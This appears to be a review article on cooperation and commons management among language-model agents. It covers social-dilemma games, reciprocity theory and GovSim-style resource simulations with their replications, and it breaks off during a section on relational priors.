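# Cooperation, reciprocity and commons management among language-model agents

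## What problem are the agents being asked to solve?

Researchers who study cooperation among language-model agents borrow their experiments from economics and evolutionary biology. They choose a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but the group suffers if everyone does, and they have language models play it in place of people. A language-model agent here is a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) that chooses actions in a simulation. Each round, the simulation gives the model a written account of the rules and earlier rounds, and the model returns a decision, such as a number of points to give away. The simulation then calculates the payoffs and adds them to the record for the next round.

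Whether agents cooperate matters in practice. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) expect LLM agents to act soon for large numbers of people and companies. Their example is an agent that books tables at many restaurants and cancels most of them at the last minute. One such agent is a nuisance, but if every agent did this, restaurants could no longer rely on reservations.

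The text that agents receive varies between studies. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each agent the rules, its own last five rounds and anonymous records of the other players, then asked for a decision and a reason for it. They deliberately named no goal. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to finish with as many units as possible. Generosity therefore means something slightly different in the two studies, because an agent told to maximise its units has to expect that giving will increase its total, while an agent with no stated goal can give for any reason or none.

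### The three games

In a social dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. Three versions recur in research on language-model agents.

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, that anyone can draw on and that overuse depletes. The classic description is in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides how many cattle to keep. The owner of an extra animal gets the whole gain from it, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose ten herdsmen share the land, and one more cow brings its owner 1 unit and does 2 units of damage. The owner bears only 0.2 units of that damage, so it makes sense for him to add the cow even though the group loses overall. The other nine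 herdsmen have the same incentive. The fishing simulations that researchers have built for language-model agents have this structure, with a stock that regrows unless the agents take too much.

In a public goods game the temptation is to give too little. Each player starts with an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by some factor and split equally, whoever contributed. A player's payoff is what the player kept, plus the multiplied pot divided by the number of players:

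π = (e − g) + αG / N

Here e is the endowment, g the player's own contribution, G the sum of all contributions, α the multiplier and N the number of players. The multiplier has to lie between 1 and N, so that each point contributed increases the group's total payoff but returns less than a point to the player who contributed it.

Four players each start with 20 points. Points put in the pot are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each one returns 0.4 points to every player. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used these numbers with people, and *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses them with groups of four language-model agents. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

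| Players who contribute all 20 | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A free rider is a player who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. In this game, a lone free rider ends with 44 points and the three contributors with 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player who switches from contributing everything to contributing nothing gains 12 points, and each of the other three loses 8. Selfish players who work this out all contribute nothing and end with 20 points each, when they could each have had 32 if everyone had contributed everything.

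The donor game involves only two players at a time, paired at random. In the textbook version, the donor gives up an amount c and the partner receives a larger benefit b. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, each agent starts with 10 units, the donor chooses how many to give up, and the partner receives twice that number. The two roles alternate from round to round. Everyone ends up with more if everyone gives, but any single agent does better in the short run by keeping its units.

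In the donor game, unlike the others, a donor faces one particular partner and can refuse to help. Donors can therefore choose to help only those who deserve it, whereas a contributor to a common pot cannot keep a free rider from sharing in it. This difference shapes the research on the donor game.

### Reciprocity and reputation

Direct reciprocity is helping someone because that person may help you later, so it requires the same two players to meet repeatedly. Indirect reciprocity is helping someone because others will learn of it and help you in turn, and it can work between strangers who never meet again. To study indirect reciprocity on its own, Vallinder and Hughes never paired the same two agents twice. They also didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be, because an agent that knows it is in the last round has no future reward to protect.

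*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gives the standard account of how indirect reciprocity might be sustained. Every player has an image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A player's strategy is a cut-off, the lowest score a partner can have and still receive help. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with randomly assigned cut-offs. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by a tenth of what the recipient gained, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score was not negative.

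For this to be stable against players who never help, one condition must hold. If q is the chance of knowing the partner's record, then

q × b > c

If everyone else helps partners who have a good record or no known record, a donor who refuses to help saves c now. When that donor next needs help, the partner knows of the refusal with probability q and, if so, withholds b. Refusing therefore loses more than it saves, on average, if q times b is more than c, provided the game lasts long enough for the donor to need help again. In the game that Vallinder and Hughes use, the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so by this rule refusing would be a net loss only if donors knew their partner's record more than half the time.

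Larger groups make the condition harder to meet. Nowak and Sigmund ran a version in which about ten onlookers saw each act and nobody else heard of it. On average, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

Even with good information, image scoring is vulnerable to players who help indiscriminately. Where everyone cooperates, these players earn exactly as much as those who check scores first. Nothing selects against them, so their numbers can rise by chance, and once there are enough of them, a player who never helps can move in and prosper. This cycle kept repeating in Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations. Theorists call the indiscriminate helper a second-order free rider, meaning a player who cooperates but leaves others to punish free riders.

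Under image scoring, refusing to help a bad partner lowers the refuser's own score. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, lists this as a flaw of image scoring, along with its vulnerability to mistakes. A player who fails to help by mistake gets a bad score, the next donor refuses to help that player and gets a bad score too, and the bad scores keep spreading. *A tale of two defectors* reports that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

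The usual repair is a rule of justified punishment, under which a player in good standing who refuses a bad partner keeps that standing. Observers must then know the partner's standing as well as what the donor did. Okada points out that if observers disagree about who is bad, a justified refusal looks selfish to some of them. It is also not settled whether people reason this way. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors, and the participants judged refusal of a good partner more harshly than refusal of a bad one. The earlier experiments reviewed in the paper had mixed results.

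In Vallinder and Hughes's generational donor game, each agent sees some of its partner's past behaviour. The game has no built-in rule for how to respond to it, so any norm has to come from the agents.

### Ruin or self-government

Hardin wrote that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He thought herdsmen sharing a pasture could not avoid this outcome, because each of them reasons correctly in deciding to add another animal.

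The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career gathering evidence that this is too gloomy. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reports that merely letting people talk leads them to overharvest less and earn more together. Game theorists would not expect this, because nobody can enforce the promises people make when they talk, so a selfish player should promise restraint and then take as much as before. Ostrom also draws on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world, which challenge the presumption that governments always protect such resources better than the people who use them.

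Hardin's arithmetic is correct, but Ostrom's evidence suggests that only some real users of a commons are in the position of his herdsmen, each deciding alone with no means of reaching an agreement. In a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Hardin himself described the problem as partly one of scale, with human psychology limiting how large a workable commons can be. This is much easier to reconcile with Ostrom's villages than his blanket prediction of 1968. In experiments on language-model agents, researchers start with something close to Hardin's pasture and then add what Ostrom's communities had, beginning with conversation.

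### What people do in the laboratory

At first, people contribute more than the selfish calculation implies. A working paper by Fehr and Gächter, published as a journal article in 2000, cites a survey of twelve public goods experiments in which free riding was always the most profitable choice. Average contributions were between 40% and 60% of the endowment in the opening rounds, but by the final round 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Bin Tareaf and others compare language-model agents with this human pattern of contributing about half at first and then less.

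Fehr and Gächter then tested what happens when players can punish one another. They had 112 students play in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, each player saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce their earnings. One punishment point cost 1 token and cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, while ten points cost 30 tokens and cut them to zero. Spending one's own resources to take away more of another player's is called costly punishment. A purely selfish player would never buy it, and if nobody buys it, the option should make no difference.

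The option to punish made a very large difference to contributions. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that players had almost no chance of benefiting later from punishing someone, the average contribution in the final round was 1.9 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 12.3 with it. In groups that stayed together, the figures were 3.2 and 18.2. Players received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the average of the others. In sessions where the option was introduced halfway through, contributions jumped in the next round.

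Two cautions apply to using this as a yardstick for machines. First, Bin Tareaf notes that the benchmark for punishment comes from a single experiment, whereas dozens of studies support the decline without it. Second, punishment costs both sides money. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, note that average income in these experiments was usually lower in rounds with punishment than in those without. They add that a system of sanctions is itself a public good. Everyone gains from the good behaviour it produces, including a player who contributes faithfully to the pot but lets others pay for the policing. Such a player is a second-order free rider, as the indiscriminate helper is in a different game.

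In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether 84 people would choose to live under a system of punishment despite its cost. In each of 30 rounds, players in groups of 12 chose between a public goods game without sanctions and one in which members could pay to reward or punish each other. By the last round, 92.9% were in the sanctioning group. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 among the few outside it. They also earned 51.4 tokens each, close to the 52 they would have earned with full cooperation and no punishment. Most of the cost of punishment had disappeared because hardly anyone needed to use it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted this design for language-model agents.

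In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly, with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. Contributions were far higher under sanctions in all seven, and all but the Oxford and Warsaw laboratories met every criterion for a successful replication. By the end, only 63.9% of players in Oxford had joined the sanctioning group, compared with 83.3% in Warsaw. In both cities, members of that group did not reliably earn more than the people who had avoided it.

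## Why do groups of language models exhaust a shared resource?

Much of the research on language-model agents and common-pool resources uses GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Piatti, Jin and colleagues built it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) as a software version of Hardin's pasture and added a monthly meeting among the agents.

### How GovSim works

In the main version, five agents fish in the same lake. All five are copies of one language model, with names such as John and Kate. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and every month runs the same way:

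1. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the simulation removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish one ton at a time at random until none are left.
2. A mayor, whose lines come from the simulation, announces what each agent caught.
3. The agents discuss the results in a group chat, where they can propose limits, make promises or criticise one another.
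4. The remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months. For each agent, the simulation keeps notes on past catches and conversations, and adds these notes to later prompts. Because the discussion follows the harvest, the agents choose their first catch before anyone has spoken.

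An agent earns $1,000 per ton, and its instructions are to maximise income "in the long run over many months". The instructions give no end date, so agents taking more just before the end cannot explain the collapses.

Two other scenarios use the same mathematics. In the pasture version, five shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each flock they bring eats one hectare. In the pollution version, five factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they produce pollutes 1% of the water. The grass and the clean water double each month, as the fish do.

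The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can harvest in a month without leaving a smaller stock for the next. If h(t) is the stock in month t and g is the factor by which it grows, the threshold is

f(t) = the largest x for which g × (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)

When g is 2, this is half the stock, so the group can take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent.

If all five agents take 10 tons each, the 50 tons left in the lake double to 100, and the agents can repeat this every month. If they take 12 tons each, they remove 60, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. The next month they remove 60 again, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third month they take all 40, which empties the lake. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, slightly more than the 30 it would have caught by taking 10 a month. But taking 10 a month would have given each agent 40 tons after four months and 120 after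 a year.

One greedy agent is enough to cause a collapse if the others don't react. When four agents take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 12, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 96, 88, 72 and 40, and the lake is empty in the fifth month. The greedy agent ends with at most 60 tons, half of the 120 it would have caught over the year if it had also taken 10 a month.

Selfishness alone therefore doesn't predict collapse in GovSim. An agent that cares only about its own income over many months should want the lake to last, but whether restraint serves that interest depends on what the other four agents will do. If it expects them to empty the lake anyway, holding back saves nothing, and its best response is to catch as much as possible.

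Piatti and colleagues score each group on several measures. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months, and the survival time is the number of months it lasts. Efficiency compares the group's total harvest with the 600 tons it could have taken by harvesting 50 tons every month. A group that empties the lake in the first month harvests 100 tons, an efficiency of 16.7%.

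### Most groups failed

The original experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, so its results are now historical. The paper's text reports 15 models, but its tables list 16. Each model played each story five times.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate over all 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
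| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| The other 11 models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the models, including all three versions of Llama 2 and both versions of Llama 3, used up the resource in the first month of every run. These groups had no agreement to break, because they first talked after the resource was gone.

GPT-4o's overall success rate of 53.3% combines a perfect record in the fishery with a poor one in the pasture. GPT-4-turbo's results varied even more, with success in all five fishery runs and none of the pasture runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only one quantity, the fish, while the other stories involve two, such as sheep and grass. But Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture, which doesn't fit this explanation. With five runs per story, a single run changes a model's success rate for that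 story by 20 percentage points, so only large gaps between models are meaningful.

A group can also preserve a resource but harvest too little of it. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both kept the fish from running out in every run, but GPT-4-turbo reached an efficiency of 91% and GPT-4o only 59%. The GPT-4o agents left a large share of the available fish uncaught.

### Could the agents foresee the damage?

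Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how greedy choices would affect the group in the long run. To test this, they gave each model four sets of 150 short problems and compared its scores with its average survival time in GovSim. The last column below gives R², the share of the variation in survival time between models that is explained by a straight-line fit to their test scores.

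| Test | What the model had to work out | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | The stock next month, if every agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | How much it would take itself, with no discussion; any amount up to the threshold counted as correct | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with an assumption | The most each agent can take without shrinking the stock, if all take the same | 0.76 |
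| Threshold, without the assumption | The same amount, with nothing said about what the others take | 0.82 |

These fits are close, but they are weaker evidence for the diagnosis than they seem. Stronger models do better at most things, so many tests of general ability would probably have predicted survival too. The closest fit also comes from the least independent test, the sustainable-action problems, which have almost the same wording as the game's request for a catch, with the starting stock varied. A model that overfishes in this test will tend to overfish in the first month of GovSim, whatever the reason.

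Some models fit the diagnosis badly. When told that everyone would take the same amount, Llama-3-70B found the right threshold in at least 97% of problems in all three stories, yet it emptied the resource in the first month of all 15 runs. In the pollution story, Claude 3 Opus found the threshold in 100% of problems when told this and 99% when not, but all five of its runs ended in the first month. Both models could calculate the threshold when asked to. When asked only how much to take, however, Llama-3-70B chose a sustainable amount at most 4% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 10% of the pollution problems.

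These two models, then, could work out the threshold but did not do so before choosing unless prompted. The weaker models often lacked the skill. Llama-2-70B never scored above 5% on either threshold test. In its fishery runs, the lake was empty after a month and each agent ended with exactly 20 tons, an equal share of the entire lake. This looks more like a fair division by agents that ignored the next month than like a scramble for fish.

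### What if everybody did that?

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. The idea comes from Kant's ethics, and psychologists have found that people use it to judge behaviour in social dilemmas. Piatti and colleagues thought it might make the consequences of overfishing more obvious to the agents, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month.

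This line raised average survival time by 4 months, each agent's total harvest by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku went from exhausting the lake in the first month of every fishery run to surviving all of them. Llama-3-70B did the same in the fishery and the pollution story, but still destroyed the pasture in the first month.

The sentence raises a moral question, but it also gives agents the sustainable limit. Each month the simulation calculates the sustainability threshold from the current stock and puts it in the prompt, so an agent facing a full lake is told that catching more than 10 tons each is unsustainable. An agent could do well by copying that number, without considering anyone else. The experiment didn't test the principle and the number separately, so it can't show which one helped.

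GPT-4o's results suggest that the number in the extra sentence caused the improvement. Without that sentence, its agents never ran out of fish in any fishery run, but they fished too little. With it, the average catch per agent over the year rose from 71 tons to 117, close to the maximum of 120. Knowing the exact limit would lead cautious agents to catch more fish, while a moral appeal for restraint probably wouldn't.

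Silverio and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Reproducibility Study* that most of the improvement comes from the numerical instructions. They also tried other kinds of social reasoning, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test a coordination method, omits the universalization line because it would supply reasoning that the agents are supposed to produce themselves.

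The principle can still be useful. *Kant-Q* (2026) applies it in a learning program that is not a language model. The program looks for the strategy that works best if everyone adopts it, and learns by trial and error in a simplified version of the GovSim fishery, with eight possible catches between 0 and 50 tons. It settled on 10 tons a month per agent, and the agents lasted all 12 months and collected the full 120 tons each. Asking "what if everybody did that?" was enough to find the threshold, but only because the program could try out the answers many times during training. A language-model agent in GovSim has to work out the consequences in advance or be told them.

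### Do the results hold up?

Three teams have repeated parts of the GovSim experiment. In the most detailed account, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran eight of the original models through the fishery three times each. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again survived the year, while the other six again failed, exhausting the lake's fish within two months. The universalization line again helped several of the weaker models survive. Some details differed, as one would expect from so few runs. For instance, Llama-3-8B survived every run with the universalization line, compared with one in five originally.

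Later work weakens the claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource. Silverio and colleagues got sustainable fishing from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has only 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Llama-3-70B has five times as many and never sustained the lake in the original experiment without help. Other results do fit the claim. Curvo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a large model whose weights anyone can download, sustained the lake in every run at 99.5% efficiency, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini depleted it in the first month unless the prompt included the universalization line.

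The smaller model had been trained to reason step by step. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found more generally that reasoning models outperform general-purpose models of similar size in GovSim but use more computation. They also found that stating the limit helps older models a great deal, while newer ones cope better when it is only implied. Both results would be expected if the main obstacle in GovSim is working out the threshold unprompted. These results don't show that reasoning makes models more willing to give something up for others, because in GovSim restraint also benefits the agent that practises it. In public goods games, where agents gain by free riding, reasoning models have done much worse.

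Curvo and colleagues also translated the instructions into Japanese to see whether text from a culture that values group harmony would make the agents more cooperative. It made no clear difference to survival. DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 and GPT-4o-mini lasted one. No native speaker checked the machine translation, so this is weak evidence about language and even weaker evidence about culture.

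Changing the story had a far greater effect. In another version, the agents share a house where rubbish piles up, and they must spend time and effort to clear it before the house becomes unlivable. Eight of the eleven models tested survived the year in every run, compared with three of twelve in the fishery. Llama-2-13B was one of the eight, although it had scored no more than 3% on the original threshold tests. Curvo and colleagues describe the two games as mathematically equivalent. If so, poor arithmetic can't be the whole reason models fail in the fishery, since a model with the same poor arithmetic can succeed at clearing rubbish.

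Their explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. They also noticed that agents sometimes discussed taking turns in the house but never at the lake, and they suggest that the models learned this from human writing about household chores. The second idea seems more plausible because it explains why agents discussed taking turns only in the house. A model may have learned a routine for sharing housework but none for sharing a lake, so it could succeed in the house without calculating anything. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

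In mixed groups, the lake's survival depended heavily on the first month. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others objected, and the lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake lasted the year in one run out of three. With three, it collapsed in the first month, before the DeepSeek agents could object.

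### Selfish or merely self-defeating?

In GovSim, an agent that catches nothing loses income but suffers no other harm. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a newer version of the fishery, which removes any agent that can't cover a need of seven units per round. In the harshest setting, five agents need 35 units between them, but the lake can sustainably supply only 28. Giving agents needs makes it easier to ask whether overuse is a rational choice for each agent or a mistake from everyone's point of view, including the agent's own.

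Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this with electricity in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of one model play electricity users who generate some of their own power. Each needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night and generates 7.25 during the day, which leaves the group 11 kWh short per round. The agents can draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Each can also store its daytime surplus, contribute some of it to the reserve, or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible use. If the reserve runs out, they have to buy expensive power from the grid.

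The reserve refills each day by an amount that depends on how full it is:

refill = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r the renewal rate. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4, and drops to zero when the reserve is empty. The fish in GovSim always double, but this energy comes back more slowly the further the agents draw it below half. Heavy use also wears out the reserve and lowers its capacity.

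Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the group's shortfall at 11 kWh and changed only the renewal rate. The reserve could regain at most 13.75 kWh per round in the easiest condition and 9.17 kWh in the hardest. Even in the hardest condition, the group could have sustained the reserve if each agent had cut its flexible use by roughly half a kilowatt-hour every night.

Each agent's instructions were to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They included a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but no request to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and they received no record of earlier rounds. They also didn't know that each run lasted 24 rounds.

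The table shows the reserve gap, which measures how far below half full the reserve was, on average, at the end of each round. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last three rows are computed benchmarks, which the next paragraphs explain.

| | Shortfall at 80% of the maximum refill | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
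| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Social planner (patient or impatient) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested players, patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested players, impatient | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The agents did well while the reserve could replace what they needed. Once it couldn't, all three models ran it down. In the hardest condition, the reserve was practically empty at the end of at least one round in 29 of the 30 runs. This hurt the agents themselves, who made between 93% and 99% of their emergency purchases from the grid in the second half of the run.

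Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what two kinds of ideal player would do, to find out whether this was avoidable. A social planner picks one policy for all four agents to give the group the best service over time. Self-interested players each pick the policy that is best for themselves, given what the others do, until nobody can gain much by changing. Both calculations depend on a discount factor, which sets the value of service in the next round relative to service now. Service ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% of its present value to the patient players in the table, who have a factor of 0.95, and about 35% to the impatient players, who have a factor of 0.90.

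Patient players preserve the reserve even when each acts only in its own interest. The models therefore use more of it than self-interest requires, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this overuse self-defeating. They compare the models to impatient optimisers because the gaps resemble those of self-interested players who give less weight to the future.

Impatience alone would not have drained the reserve either, because in these four conditions the social planner sustains it even with the lower discount factor. The benchmark players deplete it only when they are both impatient and self-interested, each ignoring the harm to the other three. An agent could avoid this outcome by caring more about the others or by looking further ahead.

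The comparison describes how the reserve declined, but it doesn't show what happened inside the models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same decline. The models also stopped matching impatient players in an extra condition with fast renewal and higher demand. Impatient self-interested players would have had a gap of 0.193 there, while the models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717. The models did far worse than short-sighted selfishness would explain, which makes simple misjudgment a more plausible explanation.

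A higher reasoning setting did not reliably help. In the hardest condition, it reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not improve GPT's or Grok's. These results are less encouraging about reasoning than those of the GovSim replications, though the tasks differ in important ways. GovSim agents have a memory, a monthly conversation and a threshold that is always half the stock. The energy agents start each round with only the current readings and have to judge a refill that changes as the reserve falls.

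### Newer models

No GovSim results appear to have been published for the strongest models of 2026. The energy experiment used three models from that year, but two of them are small, inexpensive members of their model families. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that four agents of equal standing kept a pool much like GovSim's near its full capacity, and that collapses became earlier and more frequent as some agents gained power over the rest. This result and DeepSeek-V3's near-perfect score suggest that the original fishery may no longer be very difficult for good models, at least when all the agents are equals.

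It's less clear whether newer models would do well because they reason about the group or because they have learned to divide by ten. The psychologist Sydney Levine, whose research on universalization inspired the GovSim prompt, is now working on this with Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution. Their project, the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), will measure how reliably current agents reason about rules and agreements, but has not yet reported results.

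## Does talking to each other help?

People who share a resource tend to overharvest less when they can talk, as Ostrom reported. Piatti and colleagues tested whether this holds for language-model agents by removing the monthly group chat from GovSim. They ran this test only on the four models that had sustained a resource in more than 10% of their original runs.

Without the chat, about 45% of the agents' harvests exceeded the sustainable limit, compared with about 24% when they could talk, a difference of about 22 percentage points. The table gives each model's average over the fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios.

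| Model | Harvests above the limit, with talk | Without talk | Months survived, with talk | Without talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 48% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21% | 56% | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 16% | 41% | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-110B | 47% | 35% | 4.5 | 5.9 |

The evidence that talk kept the resource from running out is much weaker. On average, groups that could talk lasted only about a month longer, and this difference could be due to chance. In the fishery, all four models lasted at least as long without talking. GPT-4o's silent agents exceeded the limit in 32% of their catches, but the fish still lasted the full year in every run. The fish double each month, so they can recover from some large catches if the other agents take little.

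Some of the differences can't have come from talk. In the pollution story, Claude 3 Opus used up the clean water in the first month of every run with the chat, before the agents could speak. Without the chat, its groups lasted 3.8 months on average. The first month should have been the same in both versions, so chance or some other difference between the runs must have affected the result. GPT-4o's results in the same story are better evidence that talk helps, since its agents lasted 9.2 months with the chat and 2.4 without.

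### What the agents say

Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort every message into one of eight types, which they combined into three groups. Negotiation (persuasion, disagreement and attempts to reach a consensus) made up 54% of messages. Another 45% was information, such as facts, warnings about problems and proposed solutions. The last 1% was relational talk, in which agents excuse their own behaviour or punish someone else's. One of the researchers labelled 100 messages by hand and chose the same type as GPT-4-turbo 72% of the time. Weighting each model and story equally would raise negotiation's share to 62%.

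In most of these discussions, the agents agreed on an explicit limit for each agent, at or below the sustainable amount. Holding back benefits an agent only if the others hold back too, and an agreed limit gives each agent a reason to expect that they will. It also gives the group a standard for judging the next month's catches. In the mixed groups that Curvo and colleagues tested, objections from stronger models sometimes led a weaker one to cut its catch.

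The limit that agents agree on can be too low. In one exchange, five agents had just caught 49 tons from a full lake, almost exactly the sustainable amount. One of them worried that they were "cutting it close", and another proposed a limit of 40 tons for the whole group. Under that limit, they would have given up a fifth of the fish they could safely catch. Piatti and colleagues noticed this excessive caution in GPT-4-turbo in particular, and also that agents who had taken more than the others usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

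### Agreeing on a rule without a conversation

If the agreed limit is what matters, agents might not need to talk to reach one. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents vote on a rule instead. Ten agents share a lake, and each chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the amount of fish left. Each agent also has to eat a fixed amount every round. A run ends when the fish run out or the first agent starves, so fishing too little can end it as well.

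Unlike in GovSim, nobody explains to the agents how their effort turns into fish or how quickly the lake recovers. They have to work this out from what happens to them and to the others. A norm, or shared expectation about how much to fish, develops as follows:

1. Each agent starts with a personal strategy from a list of altruistic or selfish ones. Examples are "Preserve the lake for future generations" and "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".
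2. After fishing, the agent sees how much effort the others made and how well they are doing. It can punish one of them, and it then revises its own strategy and proposes a policy for the community.
3. The agents vote on the proposals. The simulation includes the winning text, word for word, in everyone's instructions for the next round.

The agents learn from one another by seeing who does well. The simulation never copies a successful agent's strategy into another, so each agent decides for itself what to imitate.

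Gupta and colleagues ran each combination of model, starting strategies and lake ten times, for up to 50 rounds. In a poor lake, where the fish recovered slowly, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting strategies. Most differences between individual models in this lake were too small to be statistically reliable.

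In a rich lake, where the growth rate was three times as high, altruism could be a disadvantage. Altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes fished so little that an agent starved, and selfish groups often lasted longer. DeepSeek-R1 outlasted every other model and often reached the 50-round limit, especially when its agents started out selfish. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds however they started.

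The policies the agents wrote give some idea of why. In the published examples from the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by telling everyone to fish at full effort. DeepSeek-R1's agents had cut the target to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's took until round 30. DeepSeek-R1's agents later added a common fund to keep poorer villagers alive. GPT-4o was slower to limit its fishing in these examples, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as the more conservative model.

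They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups lasted an average of 16.2 rounds with neither the vote nor information about other agents, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only the vote. The average across all four versions was 21.0, which implies that groups with the complete system lasted about 23 rounds, fewer than those with only the vote. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents who watch one another may copy short-term winners. In a shrinking lake, those are likely to be the agents who overfish.

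A shared rule was not enough for every model. With only the vote, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3. The experiment had no version with free conversation, so it doesn't show whether discussion would have produced better rules than voting did.

### Friends and enemies

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how agents regard each other. They added statements about the agents' relationships to the instructions in GovSim and told the agents to consider these relationships in all their decisions. In one version, each pair of agents had an attitude score of 1, for feelings such as kindness and affection, or −1, for hostility and resentment. Other versions described how much the agents trusted or influenced each other.

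In some groups of five agents, only certain pairs had a stated relationship, and these relationships formed a chain, a star or a tree. All five agents still took part in the same group discussion, so the relationships did not restrict who could talk to whom.

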